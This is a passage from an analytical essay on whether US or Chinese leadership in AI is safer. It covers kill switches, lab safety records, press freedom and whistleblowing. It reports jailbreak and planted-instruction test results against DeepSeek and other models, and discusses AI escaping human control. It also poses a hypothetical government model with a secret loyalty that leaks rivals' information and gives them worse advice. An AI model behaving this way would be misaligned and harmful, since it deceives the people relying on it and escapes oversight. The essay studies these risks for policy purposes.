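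The replies showed that people who fear a Chinese victory often have different dangers in mind. One participant said the main concern was usually how good the future would be under Chinese control, rather than a higher chance of AI escaping human control. Another attributed about two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese victory to a greater risk of takeover by misaligned AI, and the rest to a worse future if humans stayed in charge. A third favoured a larger American lead mainly because the United States could then use some of it for safety work without an international agreement.

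Shih's account of the CCP gives the best support for the idea that China would act sooner. Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the party's top committee, oversees science and technology policy. In Shih's paraphrase to Patel, Ding said in a speech at Davos that China should invest in AI but can't go all out without knowing what the brakes are. Shih thinks the party is afraid that a foreign enemy or someone inside the party will use AI to undermine its authority, so he expects it to place people in government agencies and companies with the power to stop AI systems. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, already has a person or team who can shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has one.

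A party obsessed with keeping power has a selfish reason to stop an AI that might take power from it, so this argument doesn't require the CCP to be kind or wise. Someone with a very low opinion of the party could still trust it more on this one question than they trust a government that leaves AI companies mostly alone.

The people in charge of these brakes may be watching for the wrong thing. When Patel asked what would make officials pull the plug, Shih's example was an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could control it. But a misaligned AI might never produce anything politically sensitive. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, found that Chinese regulators still focus mostly on information security and political content, and give less attention to catastrophic misuse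 and AI that escapes human control.

Chinese officials may also hide bad news. Shih describes a system in which Xi chairs the groups that make most important decisions, nearly all the other members are junior to him, and nobody dares to disagree. Xi has purged officials who were slow to carry out his policies, and he cares a great deal about beating the United States in technology. An engineer who found signs of danger in a favoured AI project would have to report them through superiors who had strong reasons not to pass them on. An engineer who went public instead could be punished.

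Shih doesn't think Chinese leaders are ignorant, however. Experts have many channels for advising them, and the question sessions after lectures to the Politburo, the party's group of about two dozen senior leaders, are unscripted. Shih thinks Xi is probably better prepared on technology than American leaders are, especially the current ones. The weakness in the Chinese system is in getting a warning to Xi, but if one did reach and convince him, he could probably stop a Chinese project faster than an American president could stop one at a private company.

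The American government isn't ready to stop a dangerous AI either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists many American agencies with some role in frontier AI, but none is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding whether companies may release them. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but companies don't have to take part. China has a similar problem, with responsibility spread across many ministries and security agencies.

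The evidence therefore supports part of Shih's argument. The CCP has a motive to stop an AI that threatens it, and probably has people in place to do so. There is much less evidence that those people would recognise a misaligned AI in time to stop it.

### Has China chosen to slow down?

A careful country might also accept slower progress in AI, and two Chinese decisions look like examples. Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted its ban on selling them, although Chinese labs are short of computing power. Chinese courts have ruled in favour of workers whose employers replaced them with AI, and the government has publicised the rulings. If companies can't dismiss the workers that AI replaces, they have less reason to buy AI, so AI developers earn less.

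Neither decision was about dangerous AI. Beijing probably refused the H200 because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which would help the country compete harder in AI later. The court rulings protect jobs, and a lab could train an extremely dangerous model without anyone losing theirs. Still, both decisions show that the Chinese government will put other priorities ahead of the fastest possible progress in AI, which would make it easier to slow down for safety if Beijing ever wanted to.

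China may also be less interested in AGI, the most dangerous goal. The Brookings Institution's Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to make use of AI rather than reach AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to both Beijing's policies and the industry's constraints. It is hard to tell how much of this is choice, because a country with too few chips to win a race to AGI has a good reason to deny that it is in one.

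Chinese labs' behaviour suggests they would develop AI faster if they could. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of American chips on the country's AI development "huge, really huge".

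American companies also have a mixed safety record. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy that dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades nine leading AI companies, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse changes in the new policy. It also credited the company with a comparatively detailed safety framework, including commitments to outside audits.

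Commitments like these offer limited reassurance because a company can withdraw them, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one. They are also evidence about only one company, not about the American government, which would have to act if a less cautious company refused to stop.

Neither country has shown that it would halt a valuable AI project because of the risk of losing control of it. China has shown that it will accept slower AI progress for the sake of industrial policy and jobs, and one leading American company has dropped a promise to hold back for safety.

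### How carefully the labs work

A government can control how a superintelligence is used only if its labs build one that stays under control. If Chinese labs take less care, a Chinese lead would be more dangerous even if the CCP had good intentions. On LessWrong, one participant asked where to find Chinese equivalents of American safety organisations, published safety plans and protest resignations. Another pointed to evidence of a Chinese debate about AI risks, including extinction, though it is less prominent than the American one.

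Anthropic cites two results from 2025. The first is that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The second comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which reports tests by a US government centre. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

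NIST, the US standards agency, is not a neutral judge here. In the same announcement, the American commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". Earlier tests by the technology company Cisco, discussed on LessWrong, found a much smaller gap. DeepSeek's R1 let through every harmful prompt, but OpenAI's GPT-4o let through 86% and Meta's Llama 3.1 let through 96%. Being American evidently did not make these models safe, and the results depend heavily on the test and the models chosen.

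Later results are just as bad for DeepSeek. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attackers with little skill got past its safeguards in 98–100% of attempts, and a public jailbreak for the previous model worked unchanged. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused dangerous requests about weapons of mass destruction far less often than American frontier models.

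Other Chinese models do better on some tests. The cloud company Ubicloud found that a newer Kimi model scored within 1.4 points of Anthropic's Claude on standard safety benchmarks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind. Ubicloud warns that these benchmarks can hide important differences, so this is weak evidence that Kimi is as safe as Claude. The gap between Kimi and DeepSeek does suggest that Chinese labs differ a lot from one another.

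Refusing to help criminals is also only a small part of safety, because a model that refuses might still pursue goals of its own. Many Chinese labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so users can remove even good safeguards.

Company policies reveal more about preparation for losing control of AI, and they show a modest American advantage. The Future of Life Institute found that the main American developers had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It also said that these frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. They were the Chinese companies Alibaba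 and DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Protection against existential risks was the weakest category across the industry.

Chinese authorities did more about AI safety in 2026. Several agencies issued warnings about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and set standards for using it, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. China's main standards body for AI created a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing institution expanded its benchmark to cover frontier risks. In July, Concordia AI reported that Xi was attending the country's biggest AI conference for the first time.

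Few of these measures would force a lab to stop. China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, and new guidelines for AI emergencies refer only briefly to frontier risks. A major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape human control but, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, gives this medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. The state-backed benchmark has included topics such as whether models seek power, but its update for early 2025 published results only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

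American policy may be responsible for part of the gap. Asia Society reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of regulatory compliance, not as a research priority. But several people it spoke to said that American chip restrictions leave the labs with fewer resources for testing. The labs have an interest in saying so, and a chip shortage wouldn't stop them from publishing safety policies. Still, if the claim is even partly true, export controls make Chinese labs less careful while slowing them down.

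In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts Anthropic's argument that a large American lead would be safer than a close race. He cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues of AI races in which each team keeps its progress private. In that model, extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but reduce it at higher levels. Ding also expects tighter chip controls to make cooperation with China on safety harder. American labs' better safety record is a reason to prefer that they lead, but it doesn't show that a larger lead would be safer.

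## The case that neither country should have a decisive lead

A third group of writers thinks that neither the United States nor China should have commanding power over the rest of the world. They mainly oppose a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist its holder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for advantages big enough to allow "complete world domination", as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes.

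Whether any country should lead is a separate question from which one should. An American official could trust the American government far more than China's and still want both to agree not to build the systems that would put either in charge.

### If nobody can control the AI

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whose group works on AI safety, wrote *The Hopium Wars* in 2024 against what Amodei then called the "entente" strategy, in which an alliance of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep chips from its rivals, and use its AI both to gain military superiority and to reward countries that supported it. Tegmark expects China to race in response, both sides to cut corners on safety, and one of them to build AGI before anybody knows how to control it.

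Tegmark calls the race to build AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. An AGI that nobody controlled could overthrow the American government as well as the Chinese one, so the winner's elections, courts and values would make no difference.

The argument depends on AGI arriving before the means to control it. Tegmark says that developers mostly train models not to say bad things, which may not change the models' goals, and that leading companies spend much less on control than on making AI more capable. He doesn't believe companies that claim to have a secret plan for controlling AGI. A company with such a plan should publish it, he argues, so that a competitor that builds AGI first can control it. But a company might keep a real plan secret because publishing it could also help competitors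 build more capable AI.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds the same disagreement among experts. Some expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world, while others expect superintelligence to destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The two groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether its makers could control it.

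For someone less certain than Tegmark that any leader would lose control of the AI, the choice of leader still matters, but it matters less as the chance of losing control rises. In an earlier hypothetical example, American leadership reduced the risk of grave harm by 30 percentage points. If there is an 80% chance that any leader would lose control, the choice matters only in the remaining 20% of cases, and American leadership reduces the risk by 6 points. If the chance is 10%, the reduction is 27 points.

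One commenter on Tegmark's post thought the main disagreement was over whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that Amodei sees a 50–75% chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody acts to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs could reasonably accept some extra risk of losing control to keep the CCP from leading.

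Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, such as finding new medicines. Each country would set safety standards for its own benefit, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. It would keep AGI off the market until developers could give numerical safety guarantees. The United States and China could later align their standards and press other countries to adopt them. This plan requires less trust than a treaty, but both governments would have to believe that an uncontrolled AGI threatened them.

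### How a race could start a war

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe two older dangers besides loss of control: the United States might lose the race, or the race might cause a war.

AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two countries might each believe they would win a war. A country that saw its rival's AI improving very quickly might also attack before the gap became permanent. Rendall and colleagues admit that war between two nuclear powers is hard to imagine on these grounds, particularly while policymakers treat superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

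They also reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work. In their view, he assumed that China wouldn't attack first and that Washington would use the time for safety. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, defeating one of his main aims, which was to prevent lasting totalitarian rule.

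Amodei's newer proposal to slow down while keeping the American lead would reduce the danger of losing control of AI, but might do little to reduce the danger of war. As Bauschard observes, Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out, and American caution in developing AI wouldn't necessarily reassure it.

### What counts as a lead?

Bauschard accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but thinks the word "lead" is too vague to guide policy. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals.

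Bauschard thinks an advantage matters when it changes what one country can do to another. China would have a serious advantage, for example, if its AI could attack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. We would still need to know whether the Chinese system worked reliably outside a test, whether China could use it on a large scale, and whether the advantage would last after the next American model came out. A drone army would need minerals, factories and trained military units as well as better AI.

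Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool when discussing China. This is slightly unfair, because in a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk building misaligned AI, and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided that risk. The weaker part of the passage is Amodei's statement that American companies are "carefully preventing" the same risks, since he cites cyberattacks by OpenAI's own agents as a reason to slow down in the same essay.

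Two American law professors go further. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that no one could win an AI race in a lasting way because knowledge about AI spreads too easily. For example, OpenAI said little about how o1, its first reasoning model, worked when it released the model in September 2024, but DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson think a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation.

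Arbel and Tokson acknowledge, however, that some technological leads last. The machines that make the most advanced chips depend on manufacturing skills that are very hard to copy, and leads in that technology have lasted for decades. Compute concentration relies on those machines, so an American lead in compute could last much longer than a lead in models. Arbel and Tokson also accept that AI able to improve itself could produce a durable lead if the gains were exponential, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They still consider an American lead "worth having", but not if it requires abandoning ordinary safety regulation.

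### Who says there is a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, questions whether China is trying to win. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that American companies are the ones racing to AGI. Elsewhere, in a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

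*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, 2026), by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces the story's history. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead.

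Chinese policy gives some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. According to Transformer, the country's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan refers only cautiously to exploring ways to develop general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise compute, as a serious state-led AGI project would need to.

American companies' motives don't prove that the story is false, though. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Beijing could decide to join a race later. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the story itself could convince Chinese leaders that they have to compete. If he is right that they aren't racing yet, the United States has more time for safety than Washington usually assumes.

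### Countries with little say

Other critics object that two countries are making decisions about AI for everybody. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) argues that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. Schools, hospitals and government offices around the world are starting to use AI, but people in the United States and China mostly decide which languages it supports and whose values it reflects.

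Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) gives some of the figures Vashistha cites. Between 2022 and June 2026, the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity, China received 10%, and all other countries combined received 18%. Three-quarters of the researchers who published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked for employers in the United States or China.

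Vashistha's objection would apply even to a leading country that treated foreigners well, because they would still have no part in its decisions. Showing that one country is safer therefore can't answer the objection.

Smaller countries have some choices. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization within about three weeks (Chan and Tang, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn between them*, 2026). India and the Gulf states are also expanding what they offer, according to *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026).

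Choosing a supplier gives a country some bargaining power, though not much control over what the supplier builds. The country would probably lose that power if either the United States or China gained a decisive lead. For a country like Kazakhstan, continued competition may be better than victory by the more democratic side.

### Why the comparison returns

A defender of American leadership can accept much of this and still ask what should happen if the two governments don't reach an agreement. Washington alone can't ensure that neither country leads. If it stopped and Beijing continued, China would eventually move ahead, which is why Bauschard doesn't recommend stopping.

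The two governments have made only modest agreements so far. In September 2026, they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the new dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

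A stricter agreement would be hard to enforce. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the necessary monitoring, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Without an agreement, one country will be ahead, so even people who would prefer that neither led have to consider which leader would be less dangerous. Someone who thinks an agreement has a 20% chance of success, for example, still needs a view about the other 80%.

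This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the United States should seek a decisive lead. Preparing for the talks to fail can make failure more likely, since Beijing may see measures to preserve an American lead as a reason to race. Someone could also prefer a slight American lead as the second-best outcome and still oppose giving the United States enough power to dominate everyone else. And if Tegmark is right that nobody could control the AI, neither country would be a safer leader.

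### Which decisions depend on the comparison?

An official deciding whether to license the sale of advanced chips to China can't stay neutral on the American lead in AI, because approving the sale would help China catch up in compute and refusing it would help preserve the lead. The official therefore needs some view about whether that lead is good for the world, though other considerations matter too. For example, David Sacks, who served as President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to make its own.

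The United States and China can negotiate limits on AI without agreeing on which government is worse, since each can benefit from an agreement that keeps the other from building an uncontrollable AI. Each can also benefit from sharing methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials didn't have to think well of Soviet leaders to see that an accidental launch would be bad for both countries.

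Safety rules for American companies are a less clear case, because they could slow those companies down. But *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that the effect on the American lead would be so small that we can't be sure it would be negative. If so, Congress could pass such rules without first settling which country should lead.

### Where the three positions divide

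Whether anybody can control a superintelligence is a technical question, and comparing governments won't answer it. If people can control one, the case for American leadership, the case that the difference is small or favours China, and the case against any decisive lead divide on four points:

1. Do American checks still work? The case for American leadership requires them to stop a president from misusing AI in the middle of a term. Opponents of any decisive lead doubt that a country's institutions could restrain a leader with so much power.
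2. Can Americans reverse the decline of their democracy? If they can, a bad administration is a temporary danger. If they can't, the United States loses much of its advantage over China.
3. Will AI remove the checks that remain, by ending governments' dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers?
4. Whose interests count? People outside both countries have more reason to ask how each one behaves abroad, and Vashistha would add that they should have a say in how AI develops.

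## Whether the press could expose an abuse of AI

Congress can't investigate the government's misuse of AI, and voters can't punish it, unless they find out about it. An official who learns of it could refuse to take part, but a more willing colleague could take over. So to stop the misuse, someone who knows about it usually has to tell a person outside the chain of command who can publish it.

AI lets a government act with far fewer people, so fewer people might tell a reporter about an abuse. If they all keep quiet, even a completely free press will have nothing to report.

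### How the two countries compare

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a Paris-based press freedom group, ranks 180 countries each year on journalists' safety and on the political, legal, economic and social conditions they work in. The United States fell seven places in the 2026 index (RSF, 2026) and now ranks 64th (CBS News, *Press freedom worldwide is at lowest level in 25 years*). China ranks 178th, above only North Korea and Eritrea, and its score fell from 14.80 to 13.85 out of 100 (State Media Monitor, *China*).

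The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), an American nonprofit, counts the journalists in jail for their work on December 1 each year. It found 330 worldwide in 2025, and China held the most, according to CPJ's *Journalist jailings imperil a free press worldwide* (2026). NDTV's *Over 300 Journalists In Jail For 5th Straight Year* puts the Chinese total at 50. The United States detained one journalist, Mario Guevara, for months in 2025 and deported him before the count. CPJ's *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* adds the country to its list of jailers because of his detention.

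| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| RSF rank, 2026 (of 180) | 64 | 178 |
| RSF score, 2025 (0–100) | 65.5 | 14.80 |
| Journalists in jail on December 1, 2025 (CPJ) | 0 | 50 |

The American score in the table comes from nomad.watch's *United States*, which republishes RSF's figures. RSF, which uses a wider definition than CPJ when it counts prisoners, found 110 journalists and three media workers in Chinese detention, according to IANS's *China remains world's largest prison for journalists*.

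Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's American score for freedom of expression is falling, and that the indicators for government efforts to censor the media, harassment of journalists, and how often major outlets criticise the government fell fastest. Stelter (2026) notes in *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* that the United States still scores far above most countries on this measure.

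### Pressure on American news organisations

The government has more power over television stations than over newspapers or websites because stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way" (Fortune, 2026). ABC and its owner, Disney, temporarily suspended Kimmel's show.

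In April 2026 President Trump told ABC to fire Kimmel over another joke. The next day, the FCC ordered eight Disney-owned stations to apply for new licences at least two years early, according to Bloomberg's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). The FCC said it was investigating possible "unlawful discrimination", and Carr argued that broadcasters have a duty to serve the public interest. The FCC can order early reviews but rarely does, according to WSHU (2026). But Carr also said that ABC's decision not to air a speech by Trump in July could count against the stations, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. His statement is hard to reconcile with an inquiry into discrimination.

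A federal judge blocked the review in November (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*). The FCC says that the ruling is wrong and that it expects to win the case. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, called the agency a "paper tiger" whose threats fail when broadcasters fight back (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). Disney could afford to fight, but a small station might drop a critical story to avoid the legal bills.

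Trump has also sued, as a private citizen, *The Wall Street Journal* over its reporting on his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and *The New York Times* over its reporting on his finances and the 2024 election. He says the coverage was false and defamatory. Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million to settle another of his lawsuits while waiting for the FCC to approve its sale to Skydance, according to Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026). Skydance's head is the son of Larry Ellison, a billionaire ally of the president. Carr welcomed Skydance's promise to make changes at CBS and said Americans no longer trusted the national news media to report fairly.

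Local television ownership is also changing. A statement on the FCC's website accuses the agency of rushing through the merger of two large station groups, Nexstar and TEGNA, as a favour to "powerful friends of this administration". Carr has defended larger station groups as a counterweight to the national networks. Both claims could be true, but a merger leaves fewer independent newsrooms for a source to approach.

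The administration has also restricted reporters' access. The White House now chooses which reporters may cover the president up close, and says this admits outlets that the old system excluded. The Defense Department required reporters to publish only "authorized" information, as Nord and colleagues note. It defended its rules as protecting national security. A reporter who followed that requirement could not expose a secret misuse of AI by the military.

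None of this has stopped major outlets from publishing stories that embarrass the government. *The New York Times* revealed that a failed military operation in North Korea during Trump's first term killed civilians. *The Washington Post* has reported on deadly American strikes on boats in the Caribbean. Stories that editors dropped are much harder to identify, and V-Dem's experts think self-censorship is growing.

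### Pressure on their sources

The government's pursuit of leakers probably threatens the press's ability to expose a secret AI project more than its quarrels with broadcasters do. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of a *Washington Post* reporter and seized her devices. The Justice Department later ordered reporters at the *Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* to testify before a grand jury, then withdrew the orders without explanation, according to *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026).

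The department has not withdrawn its demand that Matthew Cole, one of the journalists behind the North Korea story, name his sources. It also secretly obtained his phone records, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist’s sources*. In July a magistrate judge recommended that the court reject Cole's objection. If the court agrees, he may have to choose between naming his sources and facing heavy fines or jail.

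Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in June that "reporters are not our targets", and that the government has to investigate people who reveal national secrets. The Justice Department repeated this in July, after subpoenaing reporters at *The New York Times*, and added that every administration has dealt with such leaks (The Right Scoop's *DOJ responds to NY Times over reporters being subpoenaed* (2026) reproduces the statement). Earlier presidents of both parties prosecuted leakers. But Blanche's assurance doesn't cover reporters' sources. The Reuters Institute notes that Trump has gone further and threatened to prosecute reporters for treason.

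Private lawsuits create a similar danger. A scientist subpoenaed a journalist to learn the names of her confidential sources. Stern (2026) argues in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that investigative reporting will suffer if the Supreme Court doesn't take up the case. Congress could protect reporters from most such demands by passing the PRESS Act.

### The Chinese system

China has no independent national news organisation that could play the role of the *Times* or the *Post*. State Media Monitor examined 17 active Chinese media organisations and found none with an independent board or a charter protecting its editors. The party's Central Publicity Department directs the press and sends outlets a daily list of topics to promote and topics to avoid, according to an older RSF profile that NewsMuseum reproduces. The official news agency, Xinhua, describes its staff as party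 people first and Xinhua people second.

China also restricts people outside the official press. News websites need a government licence, and private companies may not do their own reporting on politics. Social media platforms must know their users' real identities and delete forbidden posts. The government's filtering system, often called the Great Firewall, blocks many foreign news sites.

China applies similar rules to AI models. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) explain that companies must make their models uphold "core socialist values" and must keep politically sensitive material out of the training data. *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, supplies developers with approved training text. As people come to rely on AI for news, these rules could hide a scandal even from someone who asks a model about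 it directly.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama compared rules on AI and free expression in the United States, the European Union, China, Brazil, India and South Korea, and ranked the United States as the most protective of speech and China as the least. They also criticised a White House order against "woke AI", which tells agencies to buy only models that meet tests of truthfulness and neutrality. The order covers only government purchases and requires fairly little in practice, but it gives companies that want government contracts a reason to guess which answers officials would like.

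### If an American lab employee found a secret loyalty

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company discovers that a model used across the government secretly serves one senior official. It passes private information about rivals to that official and gives those rivals subtly worse advice.

The engineer could first report the secret loyalty inside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to let employees report dangers anonymously. It also forbids companies from punishing certain employees for warning managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. An internal report would help if the company's leaders didn't know about the loyalty, but if they had agreed to it, they would learn from the report that somebody had found out.

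The California law protects only employees whose work involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It mainly covers "catastrophic" risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Using a model to quietly help an official gain power might not qualify. The state's general whistleblower law could fill part of this gap, because it protects workers who report suspected crimes to the authorities. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would cover more risks, including dangers to national security.

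If the project was classified, the engineer could lawfully go to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees. Both routes have weakened, because the president has dismissed many inspectors general and Congress now oversees the executive much less.

The engineer could still go to a newspaper, but the California law doesn't protect employees who do, so the company could fire the engineer and perhaps sue. If the material was classified, the government could also prosecute under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison for each offence and doesn't let defendants argue that the leak served the public. Investigators might also obtain the reporter's phone records, as they did with Cole's.

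A reporter with solid evidence of an abuse would have many places to publish it. Newspapers and websites need no licence, and hundreds of them compete for such stories. If one editor were afraid of the government, another editor or a foreign newspaper could publish the story. Experts outside the company might then be able to test the model themselves.

### If a Chinese lab employee found one

An engineer at a Chinese company who wanted to expose an abuse would first have trouble explaining what was wrong, because Chinese law already requires models to serve the party's political goals. The engineer would need to show that the company's model served one official at the party's expense.

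The party would want to know about that unless the official was its leader. Its discipline commission accepts reports of misconduct by officials and has brought down many powerful ones. The engineer's report might therefore lead to action if the official was a provincial leader or somebody Xi already distrusted. But if the model served Xi or a close ally, the commission would answer to the person the engineer was accusing.

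No Chinese newspaper could print the story without the party's permission, and platforms would delete posts about it. A foreign reporter could publish it abroad, but Chinese courts can sentence people to life in prison for giving state secrets to foreigners. The US government has also weakened one outlet for such stories. Its cuts to government-funded broadcasters led to closures, suspensions and downsizing at services including Radio Free Asia, which reports on China (The Washington Times, 2026).

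The Covid outbreak shows what can happen to people who speak out in China. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new virus, and withdrew the reprimand only after his death from Covid caused public anger. Zhang Zhan, who reported on the outbreak, spent four years in prison, and the authorities later detained her again, according to RSF's *The Chinese regime’s fierce repression of journalists*. Li's warning did reach the public, so Chinese censorship isn't perfect. But Li and Zhang described events that thousands of people could see, whereas only a few engineers might know about a model's secret loyalty.

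China does have one advantage, because many of its labs release open-weight models. A researcher in another country could look for a hidden loyalty in them without help from an insider. American companies keep the weights of most of their best models private. But neither government is likely to publish a model built for its own secret use.

### How much of the American advantage remains

The United States still has a very large advantage over China once a reporter has evidence of an abuse. The advantage is smaller, and shrinking, at the earlier stage when an insider decides whether to talk. Exposing an abuse requires both steps, so press freedom rankings can hide this difference.

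Suppose an American insider has a 50% chance of talking to a reporter, and the press has a 90% chance of publishing what it learns. The chance of exposure is then 45%. If fear of prosecution cuts the insider's chance of talking to 10%, the chance of exposure falls to 9%, even though the press is as free as before. In China, both chances would probably be very low.

The press could also expose an abuse too late to stop it. *The New York Times* published the North Korea story about six years after the operation, and a similar delay could last longer than America's lead in AI.

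Losing more broadcasters would hurt, especially because many people get their news from television, but the American advantage would remain as long as newspapers and websites could still publish. Two other changes would do more damage. If courts routinely made reporters identify their sources, few insiders would trust a promise of confidentiality. And if the government began convicting journalists for publishing secrets, as Trump's threats of treason charges suggest it might try to, editors would have a strong reason to turn the engineer away. The engineer could still send the evidence abroad, but the risk would be much closer to what a Chinese engineer already faces.

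The protections for AI employees are also fragile because they depend heavily on California law. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama note that a White House order created a task force to challenge state AI laws. If California lost its law before Congress passed a replacement, AI employees would have to rely on general whistleblower laws written for other kinds of wrongdoing.

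## Whether courts could order the government to stop

A newspaper can expose a misuse of AI but can't end it. A court can order officials to stop, and it doesn't have to wait for Congress or the next election. For that to work, four things have to go right:

1. Somebody has to be able to bring a case.
2. A judge has to be willing to rule against the government.
3. The government has to obey.
4. The ruling has to last on appeal.

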